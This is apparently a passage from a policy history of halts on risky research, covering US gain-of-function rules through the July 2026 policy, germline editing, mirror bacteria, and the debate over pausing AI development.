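People on both sides of the debate liked parts of the policy. In an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave it an A minus for clarity but complained that the public would learn little about the studies under review. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has worried more about rules obstructing useful research, thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it. Institutions had a year to prepare before the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

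### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace the 2024 policy. *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025) says that earlier rules lacked enforcement and transparency. It also says that laboratory incidents "likely caused COVID-19", a stronger claim than the expert survey supports.

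The order required agencies to immediately end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and to suspend funding for it elsewhere. It gave the White House science office 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to write a permanent policy. It also asked for a plan within 180 days to deal with research that the government didn't fund.

Scientists had to stop work before anyone had explained in detail which research was dangerous. In June NIH told its researchers to identify affected projects. It defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more transmissible or more able to cause disease, according to the University of Maine's *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025). The definition doesn't specify how large the increase must be or whether the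 result must be capable of threatening the public.

Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the suspensions reached 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, which makes it an odd focus for a list meant to prevent pandemics. Some of the projects studied antibodies and did not directly involve altering a pathogen. The 2014 pause had similarly halted mouse research on MERS, but NIH exempted those projects within weeks. The tuberculosis work was still on hold in September 2026.

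The permanent policy did not come out by its September 2025 deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had briefly advised NIH and seen drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing the deadline. The delay frustrated both Nickels, who wanted strong restrictions, and the scientists whose work had stopped. The policy came out in July 2026, dated 20 July, more than ten months late.

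### From a pause to a ban

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the pause with two rules. The government will not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might be dangerous, an independent review body must first check that it is not covered by the ban.

The ban covers projects that meet two criteria. First, the project must aim at, achieve or carry a "substantial risk" of one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing which species or tissues it infects, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Second, it must be capable of causing serious harm to society, such as a surge of patients that hospitals can't handle or major losses in farming.

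The seven outcomes closely follow a list in federal policy from 2012. That policy required extra oversight for experiments on the list, but only if they used one of 15 named agents or toxins. The new policy applies nearly the same list to every biological agent and forbids the funding. Only the second test therefore keeps many ordinary experiments from falling under the ban.

| Date | What the rule covered | What happened to the work |
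|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Researchers stopped voluntarily |
| October 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No new federal money |
| December 2017 | Creating or using enhanced pathogens likely to cause a severe pandemic | Review by HHS |
| May 2024 | Certain experiments on listed agents, and altered pathogens with greater pandemic potential | Review by institutions and funders |
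| June 2025 | Making any disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible | Suspension, or termination for some foreign work |
| July 2026 | Any biological agent, seven outcomes, and possible serious harm to society | Funding ban, with review of uncertain cases |

The line between banned and reviewable work is unclear. The policy bans projects that carry a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes and requires review for those that merely have the potential for one, defined as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider "non-trivial". If a virologist thinks an experiment has a 5 percent chance of producing a more transmissible virus, that is surely non-trivial, but the policy gives no number for deciding whether it is also substantial.

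Other passages are difficult to reconcile. The policy describes research whose benefits cannot outweigh its risks, but includes a footnote with instructions to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Scientists whose work passes review must follow a risk mitigation plan, but the policy defines that plan to exclude any plan for carrying out potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, the kind of research that needs one.

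Lipsitch, who had moved to Stanford and still wanted tighter control, thought the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes him and reports that other supporters of regulation also worried about the policy's vague wording.

The penalties give institutions a reason to interpret the definition broadly. A scientist who fails to recognize and report banned work can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of declarations that a project is safe. Submitting a harmless project carries no comparable penalty, although it could mean months of waiting. Under the narrower 2017 rules, a researcher could usually avoid delay by arguing that a project fell outside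 the definition.

The review body should answer within 90 days where practicable, or 30 for urgent work, but the policy doesn't release the funding if the body misses the deadline. American drug law after 1962 is similar in that respect. However, the reviewers will have less data to assess than drug regulators, who can examine trial results, because the proposed experiments haven't been done yet.

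### A pause waiting for paperwork

The 40 projects remained suspended under the new policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, says the suspension will end once agencies have issued their guidance and the government has set up its review mechanisms. Agencies can then begin processing the projects under the new rules. Some of the projects may fall under the permanent ban.

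This condition for lifting the pause is clearer than the one in 2012, but as in 2014, only officials can meet it. A tuberculosis researcher can't write NIH's guidance, whereas Boeing could end the grounding of the 737 MAX by fixing its software and arranging new training.

The review body was due by 18 October 2026, and guidance for research institutions by 17 November. The policy also gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance, so it isn't clear which deadline matters for the suspended projects. A week after the November deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* page still told its scientists that the projects were paused and to watch for instructions. By then the suspension had lasted more than 18 months.

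NIH was revising its general biosafety rules at the same time. In August, NIH (2026) published a draft that would replace the guidelines that grew out of the recombinant DNA debate with rules covering all biological hazards.

### How far the money reaches

A funding pause doesn't cover privately funded scientists, and few other American rules do. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no general federal law enforces laboratory biosafety with penalties. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous agents and toxins, even in privately funded research.

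The 2026 policy extends the conditions on federal funding as far as it can. A university that receives any federal money for the life sciences must look for dangerous gain-of-function work in all its laboratories and report privately funded cases once a year. The U.S. government only encourages institutions with no federal money to follow similar rules, and warns that failing to do so could count against them if they ever apply for funding. It admits in a footnote that it would need new legislation to stop all such research by American organizations.

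Foreign laboratories are even harder to control. American money once gave NIH influence over Fouchier's work in Rotterdam, which is why he had to wait for American rules in 2013. NIH loses that influence when it ends a foreign grant, which is a disadvantage of permanent bans. A laboratory under a temporary pause still hopes for more money, but one that has found another funder has little reason to follow NIH's rules.

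Funding pauses missed private and foreign work, but they still reached much of the relevant research because there is little market for more transmissible viruses. A scientist who makes one needs an expensive laboratory and usually hopes to publish a paper rather than sell a product.

### Did the pauses reduce the risk?

Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby tried to put a number on the danger in 2014. They started with records from American high-containment laboratories, which suggested about a 0.2 percent chance of an accidental infection for each laboratory in a year. They then assumed a 5 to 60 percent chance that somebody infected with a highly transmissible flu virus would start a widespread outbreak. Multiplying the two gives

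0.2% × 5% to 60% = about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year.

Such a pandemic could kill from millions to over a billion people, so even this small probability implied a large expected number of deaths.

Fouchier objected that the accident records came from different laboratories working on different organisms. His own staff had extra equipment, training and vaccination, and would go into quarantine after an exposure. His estimate implied less than one such accident in a billion years, so the two sides disagreed by a factor of at least 100,000.

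No pandemic came from the laboratories stopped by the 2014 pause, but this doesn't show which estimate is right, because under both estimates a pandemic was unlikely even without the pause. Suppose the pause stopped one laboratory for each of the 11 projects that never received an exemption, for the full 38 months, or about 35 laboratory-years. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, the chance that the pause prevented a pandemic was roughly 0.35 to 3.5 percent. By Fouchier's, it was practically zero.

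Even the 3.5 percent is too high, because many of the 11 projects would not have made a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and NIH later allowed some of the riskiest work to resume. A pause only postpones the danger unless scientists use the time to find a safer method or improve their laboratories. But if Lipsitch and Inglesby were even roughly right, reducing the chance of a pandemic by a percentage point would still have been worth far more than avoiding a delay to 11 projects.

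Virologists who oppose the restrictions point to the benefits those projects might have produced. Health agencies look for known mutations when they judge how dangerous a new flu strain is, and the ferret experiments identified more of them. Animal versions of a disease let scientists test vaccines before an outbreak. ASM (2026), a microbiologists' organization formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, warned that the July policy's broad definitions would impede the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

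Critics answer that a mutation found in one strain may have a different effect in another, and that health agencies don't test enough animals to spot every warning in time. Nobody has shown that a particular vaccine arrived late because of the 2014 pause, but it's equally difficult to identify a discovery that scientists didn't make, so this isn't strong evidence that nothing was lost. The clearest measurable loss is the time taken from projects, such as the MERS and tuberculosis work, that posed little of the danger the pauses were meant to prevent. Better definitions could have avoided much of this delay without reducing safety.

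### The comparison with AI in 2026

Several writers drew parallels between biosecurity and AI in the autumn of 2026. In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) compared warnings about superintelligent AI with the earlier warnings about pandemic experiments, and asked whether the warnings were overblown. He noted that experts put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 1 to 50 percent. Lipsitch's and Fouchier's estimates of the risk from pandemic experiments were much further apart, even though they had accident records to argue about. An AI regulator would have even less of a record to work from.

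The virologist Angela Rasmussen was irritated by the comparison. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she satirically imagined how the public might react if virologists behaved as AI developers do. She pointed out that virologists already have to follow institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks.

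She is right about the difference in oversight. A laboratory that wants to keep the most dangerous strains of H5N1 must register with the federal government, whoever pays for its work, while a company needs no similar registration to keep the weights of a powerful AI model. But the Congressional Research Service found large gaps in the rules for viruses, and years of regulation had not produced a stable definition of the experiments that worried people most. AI regulators would start with fewer rules and a technology that changes faster.

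Panjabi suggests deciding in advance what evidence should trigger which action. In 2023, after H5N1 infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, the national security adviser asked whether to alert President Biden immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people. They checked records from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases, and decided not to alert him immediately.

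For AI, he would watch for evidence that someone without biological expertise had used a model to solve laboratory problems that normally require an expert. He would also watch for orders of dangerous DNA designed by a model, and for proof that AI had greatly reduced the practical experience needed for such work. Each sign would trigger a specific response, such as independent testing of models before release or stricter screening by companies that make DNA.

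This would help with a weakness of the virus pauses, which began after a controversy or an accident, before officials had worked out the details. Panjabi's triggers mostly cover when to start a restriction, so it would be even more useful if governments also agreed on what evidence would end one. The triggers could also be hard to detect, because a person who uses AI to solve a dangerous laboratory problem has good reason to hide it.

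The Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* argues for federal guardrails on AI but against anything as drastic as the ban on virus research. A funding ban would have little effect on the leading AI companies anyway, because their money comes from customers and investors. The government could refuse to buy their products, but a company with enough other customers could still release a model without government approval.

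The July policy mostly doesn't restrict AI. It covers plans to create or modify dangerous agents designed by computer, but it forbids the computer work only if a foreign entity of concern is involved. A scientist may therefore lose federal funding for making a dangerous virus in a laboratory but keep it for developing software that could help someone else design one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will set up a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

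## Human germline editing and mirror bacteria: halts before an industry exists, 2015 to 2026

Virologists had already made their ferret viruses when they first paused that work. Scientists called for a halt much earlier in the development of two other technologies, before anyone was selling either. One is germline editing, which changes genes that children will pass on to their own children, and the other is building bacteria from mirror-image molecules. Investors have since put money into germline editing, so there is now some evidence of what happens to early restraint when companies enter the field.

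### Changes that children inherit

Germline editing alters the DNA of sperm, eggs or early embryos. The change can reach every cell of the resulting child, including eggs or sperm, so later generations may inherit it. Somatic editing alters other cells in a patient's body, so any mistake normally affects only that patient. In 2023 the FDA approved the first somatic treatment made with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The treatment is for sickle cell disease.

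Embryos are harder to edit safely because CRISPR may change some cells and miss others, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a tenth of the cells carry a harmful mistake and the clinic tests five at random, it will miss the mistake 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can avoid this without editing by creating several embryos through in vitro fertilization (IVF) and choosing a healthy one. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene that causes disease only when both copies are faulty, about three quarters of their embryos will not have the disease. The medical case for editing is strongest for couples whose embryos would all be affected. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 19 disorders, of fewer than a dozen births a year to such couples in the United States.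 There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common.

### A summit and a budget clause

Early in 2015, Edward Lanphier, who chaired the trade group Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and several colleagues asked scientists to stop editing human reproductive cells, even in the laboratory. Medical Brief's *'Don't edit the human germ line' call* reports that they feared a public backlash against other gene therapies, which companies were already testing on patients.

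That December the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore chaired its organizing committee and Paul Berg sat on it, four decades after both helped organize Asilomar. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing*, the committee proposed a narrower restriction than Lanphier had. Scientists could go on editing embryos for research but should not use them to start a pregnancy. Clinical use would be irresponsible until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed on the particular use. Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities* quotes the committee's finding that no proposal yet met these criteria, and its advice to revisit the question regularly. The committee didn't explain how anyone would measure agreement in society.

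The same month, the U.S. Congress added a clause, known as a rider, to a spending law. The rider bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge any application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification. Such an application counts as never received, so the usual 30-day wait before a drug trial never starts.

Unlike NIH's funding pauses, the rider withholds money from the regulator rather than from scientists, so it also blocks companies with private backers. It is easy to undo, because Congress has to renew it every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee restored it within weeks. As a side effect, its wording blocks a technique, allowed in Britain since 2015, that replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy.

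### The first edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from infecting his children by washing his sperm, so the girls had little to gain from the experiment.

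He Jiankui worked mostly in secret, but several American scientists knew of his plans and none raised a public alarm. Gossip might have exposed cheating on the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but it made no difference in his case.

His announcement came just before a second summit, in Hong Kong. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) referred back to the 2015 position and condemned the experiment. It also said it was time to define a careful route towards clinical trials, which some critics found a strange response to a scandal.

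China had no specific criminal law against what he had done. Prosecutors charged him with illegal medical practice, and he served three years in prison, according to a Wired article excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

A third baby from his experiment was born in 2019. The same center, which campaigns against heritable editing, knew of no other gene-edited babies when it published *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* in 2025. The prison sentence may have deterred imitators, but embryo editing also remained unreliable, so doctors who wanted to avoid a disaster had good reason to wait even without the threat of prison.

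### Disagreement over a moratorium

In March 2019 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on edited babies, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Berg signed, as did Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing. The signatories wanted each country to voluntarily forbid clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, explained its reasons, and found broad agreement among its people.

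The lead author, Eric Lander, stressed that the moratorium was meant to gain time. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* supported the call but expected the discussion to end in a permanent ban. People who distrust pauses often suspect that supporters want a permanent ban.

Jennifer Doudna, Charpentier's collaborator on CRISPR, didn't sign the *Nature* proposal. She preferred strict regulation because she thought moratoria had no clear end and offered no path to responsible use. The proposal did suggest an end date, but the test that came afterwards was as vague as the one in 2015. Baltimore disliked the word "moratorium" because it suggested fixed rules, and he wanted scientists to stay flexible. Another, more practical objection was that He Jiankui had ignored the existing consensus, and the next person like him could ignore a moratorium. A national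 law would at least have barred the clinics and hospitals he needed from helping him.

Lanphier's old trade group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, returned to the subject on 27 May 2025, when it and two scientific societies called for a worldwide ten-year halt to human germline editing (*Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). One of the societies, ISCT (2025), listed their reasons as unproven safety, few medical uses while other treatments were improving, and the lack of a global ethical consensus. The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*), though its sponsors hoped it would guide legislators.

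The members of these industry organizations mostly develop somatic treatments, so they could support a ten-year halt without delaying anything they planned to sell. A halt could also protect their business, because an embryo-editing company would compete with some of their treatments, and another scandal could frighten patients and investors away from all of them.

The halt wouldn't necessarily end after ten years, either. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argue against clinical use for "at least the next 10 years" and also want the moratorium to last until a robust system of governance exists.

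### The start-ups

By late 2025 three American start-ups were interested in making edited babies. The best funded was Preventive, in San Francisco. Business Standard (2025), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive promised not to begin human trials until it had established that the procedure was safe. But it had been searching for places where embryo editing was allowed, according to the Journal article excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*. Particle News' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo Editing Startup Preventive* reports that Preventive's co-founder, Lucas Harrington, denied that the company was preparing to implant an edited embryo.

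The other two soon closed. Bootstrap Bio, in California, stopped work in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics, in New York, shut down by March 2026. Wired, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, blamed money problems and internal conflict, neither of which has much to do with restraint. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, promptly started another company, Origin Genomics, with a similar aim. Origin Genomics and Preventive were still pursuing embryo editing in May 2026, according to *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* in Le Monde (Piquard, 2026). None of the four companies is publicly known to have started a pregnancy.

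Meanwhile the science improved. In June 2026 a group led by Dieter Egli of Columbia University reported correcting disease-related variants of two genes in human embryos with base editing, which swaps one letter of DNA for another without cutting both strands. An author from the company Nucleus Genomics said the method hadn't given the embryos an abnormal number of chromosomes, a problem the researchers had found with ordinary CRISPR in 2020. The researchers still called clinical use "premature", according to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Dattaro (2026) notes in *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* that the embryos were not meant for pregnancies.

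Patent licenses also restrict companies that want to use base editing. The Broad Institute, a research center in Massachusetts that licenses the technique, told Undark that its licenses prohibit any human germline use. A patent owner can therefore delay companies without legislation, but only until the patent expires and only in the countries that granted it.

The restraint has held for about a year since the money arrived, but the companies haven't had to give up much. A start-up without a working method loses nothing by promising to wait until editing is safe. The promise will be harder to keep when its scientists think they have succeeded and its investors want a return. The rider and the licences may matter more by then, but neither stops a couple from travelling to a foreign clinic and coming home pregnant.

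### A mirror-image cell

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, a property chemists call chirality. Natural proteins are built almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have all of these molecules in the opposite form.

A mirror bacterium's molecules would have the same chemical formulas as natural ones but reversed shapes. Immune systems recognize invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, and they cut up foreign proteins with enzymes that fit natural ones, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or respond poorly to it. Viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. It would have trouble using many natural nutrients, but some simple nutrients are identical to their mirror images, so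 it might still grow. If it did, it could threaten people, animals and plants, and there might be no way to remove it from the environment.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts. They included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had given up her own work towards a mirror cell, and Thomas Inglesby, who had estimated the risks of the bird flu experiments. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They asked scientists not to create one unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts. They did not want to stop chemists from making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

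Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium that year. John Glass, another signatory, said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life would be a very bad idea. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds that preventing its creation is harder than this agreement suggests.

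It is difficult to decide where research towards mirror bacteria should stop. Chemists now assemble mirror proteins slowly, piece by piece. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that cells use to make proteins, could produce them faster, but it would also be a step towards a whole mirror cell. Banning such parts early would give up possible medicines, but banning only the finished organism might leave somebody reckless just a short step from making one.

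The firmest funding commitment came in July 2026, when the U.S. government's biological research policy listed creating mirror organisms as a form of dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government will not fund. The entry is a single sentence in a footnote and doesn't specify how much of a mirror cell a scientist may build. As with the rest of the policy, banning privately funded work would require a new law. No government had passed such a law by September, Huxiu reports, and scientists disagreed about whether it was too early to do so. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror life, which would make a ban easier to enforce.

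### The price of stopping early

Early restraint is easier because fewer people have something to lose. When the mirror-life scientists spoke up, a halt meant changing the plans of a few laboratories. There were no customers, and no company had sales revenue to spend on lobbying. An early warning also leaves time to argue about definitions before an emergency. Officials did not have that time when they paused the virus experiments.

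The two halts had different kinds of support, though. Many countries had already banned heritable editing, often for moral reasons such as fear of eugenics, so opponents didn't have to rely on safety alone, and those objections will remain even if the technique becomes safe. The case against mirror bacteria rests almost entirely on danger, but that danger would also threaten whoever made them, whereas an embryo-editing clinic can profit while the child bears the risk.

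AI companies resemble the clinic more than the mirror-life laboratory, because they earn money from a model while other people bear much of the risk of its misuse. They already had many paying customers when the US government first restricted a model, in June 2026, so a delay immediately costs them sales and gives their customers a reason to complain. Governments could still try to restrict a particular AI capability before any product depends on it. But a general-purpose model may acquire that capability along with others that customers want, and its developer may discover this only after training.

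A skeptic could argue that germline editing and mirror bacteria are weak evidence about AI because hardly anybody wanted what scientists gave up. Medical uses of germline editing would involve fewer than a dozen American births a year, and mirror bacteria had no market at all. The medical figure understates the possible demand for edited babies, though. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that enhancement was the only real use for germline editing, and that nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies. IVF already accounts for about 96,000 American births a year, so selling to even a small share of those parents would be a substantial business. However, Undark reports that experts doubt gene editing would work for traits as complex as intelligence. Unlike the companies that have so far held back from selling edits that might not work,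 AI developers would have to hold back a product that works.

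## Researchers dispute the precedents, 2022 to 2026

The historical argument that governments can slow AI requires cases in which people gave up a technology they wanted. Katja Grace, who wrote the 2015 case study of Asilomar, offered a list in December 2022. In her experience, people who feared that AI might kill everyone were trying to make it safe and dismissed slowing it down as hopeless or extreme.

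*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that economic pressure doesn't make every valuable technology inevitable. People have held back human cloning, genetically modified food, nuclear energy and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to offset global warming) over safety or ethics. By Grace's account, the FDA barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. She concludes that the pressure is weaker than people think, and that they could choose to slow AI too. She also objects to treating a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all.

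Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law, had made a similar case that August in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Edward Teller, an American weapons physicist, planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had started or considered.

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, went on to collect such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies only if somebody expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would fall mainly on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more than a dozen candidates, three of which the group had investigated by October 2023.

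| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed early experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in total | Ethics boards expect blame for harm but little credit for speed |

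### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

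More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The Decoder named Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among them. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, also signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. In 1974, by contrast, the scientists who asked for a halt to gene splicing included those most likely to do the experiments.

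The signatories argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before, citing human cloning, germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics. Gain-of-function research was an awkward choice because the US pause on funding it had ended in 2017. Cloning and germline editing had no large industry to resist a halt. The letter was also unclear about when the pause could end. The signatories set a minimum length and asked for rules that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard nobody knew how to test.

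No pause followed. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was still continuing rapidly six months later, although the debate had made the public more uneasy. Vermeer notes that even many of the letter's authors and signatories ignored its call for a pause. Musk, for example, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute conceded a year later that the companies had, if anything, sped up. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) points instead to a flurry of government activity, including President Biden's executive order on AI, a declaration on AI safety by 28 countries, and the European Union's AI Act. The letter may have helped, but the EU had proposed its act in 2021, and ChatGPT's success would have drawn governments' attention anyway.

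### How strong was the temptation?

A technology can be worth a great deal to society without making anyone rich. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Approving the COVID-19 vaccines two months earlier would have saved many lives, but it might not have earned the drug companies much more. Nobody can charge the whole world for a cooler climate. The financial incentive that people resisted may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies can charge for every use of a model, so they should be able to keep more of the value they create.

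Nuclear weapons are a better test, because few people doubted their strategic value. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever had them, including South Africa, which dismantled its own. But many of the countries that held back had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. The two leading powers also kept building, whereas the proposed pauses in AI would have the leaders stop.

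Other examples involve little deliberate restraint. Grace mentions Alexander Fleming, who noticed a mold's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Maas describes English investors who neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. These stories show that progress is less automatic than it looks in hindsight, but a government can't plan on accidental delays.

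Maas acknowledges that the motives in his cases were mixed and that worries about risk, treaties or public opinion seem to have been decisive in only a few. He adds that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and offered no profitable products along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. He finds these conditions weak or absent in AI.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear power is hard to classify, because builders had problems besides regulation. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. The country has completed only two of the reactors it started after 1978, both in Georgia and begun in 2013.

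The case study assumes that nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal under better rules. If nuclear replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, the country would save $16 billion and avoid about 20,000 deaths from air pollution annually. The direct saving would be small compared with natural gas, which has since replaced much of the coal. So cheap gas might have discouraged new reactors in recent years even under looser rules.

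*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) traces 72 percent of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 to indirect expenses, such as engineering, planning and supervision. The cost of the containment building, meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Costs also rose when companies repeatedly built the same reactor design. This weakens a claim by AI Impacts that regulation did lasting damage by denying builders the practice that would have made plants cheaper.

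However, regulation can add indirect costs, because engineers and supervisors spent much of their time satisfying the rules. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, tried to divide the blame by comparing models of a well-run plant and a typical one. They assigned the regulator 36 percent of the extra cost of redoing work, designers and managers 43 percent, and construction firms 21 percent. These shares depend on how competent they assumed each group to be. Both modeled plants also date from 1987 and faced the same regulator, so the comparison leaves out any costs the rules added to every plant.

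Fear of another cost overrun is now enough to discourage reactor construction. The Georgia reactors went $17 billion over budget, and CSIS's *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable* reports that neither technology companies nor utilities want to risk another such overrun.

Germany and Italy are clearer examples of restraint, because they closed working reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to phase it out after the Fukushima accident in 2011. AI Impacts cites a study of the closure of half of Germany's reactors. The study estimated the annual cost at $3.4 billion, including climate damage, plus 1,100 deaths from air pollution. It estimated the benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents at $0.2 billion.

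But both countries could get electricity in other ways, and France still made about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. A country that closes its reactors at least removes the danger of an accident at home, whereas AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might put the whole world at risk. Governments may also change their minds when demand returns. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) objects that governments are weakening nuclear safety to supply power for AI.

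### The case against a pause

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, restated the skeptics' case in June 2026, after Anthropic called for the option of slowing AI worldwide. It argued that a pause would need every government and every company in the computer industry to take part. The United States, China, Russia and others don't trust one another enough to stop, and each could gain a military or business advantage by carrying on. Even if inspectors caught a major power cheating, nobody could make it comply. Enforcement would also require worldwide surveillance of computing.

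This reasoning assumes that continuing is in each country's interest. Suppose a country would gain G by continuing, but this would add a probability p of a disaster that would cost the country itself D. It does better to stop if pD is greater than G. Grace makes a similar point when she compares AI that would probably destroy its makers to a useless machine that nobody bothers to build. But governments disagree about p. If G is $1 trillion and D is $100 trillion, a government that puts p at 2 percent should stop, while one that puts it at 0.5 percent should continue.

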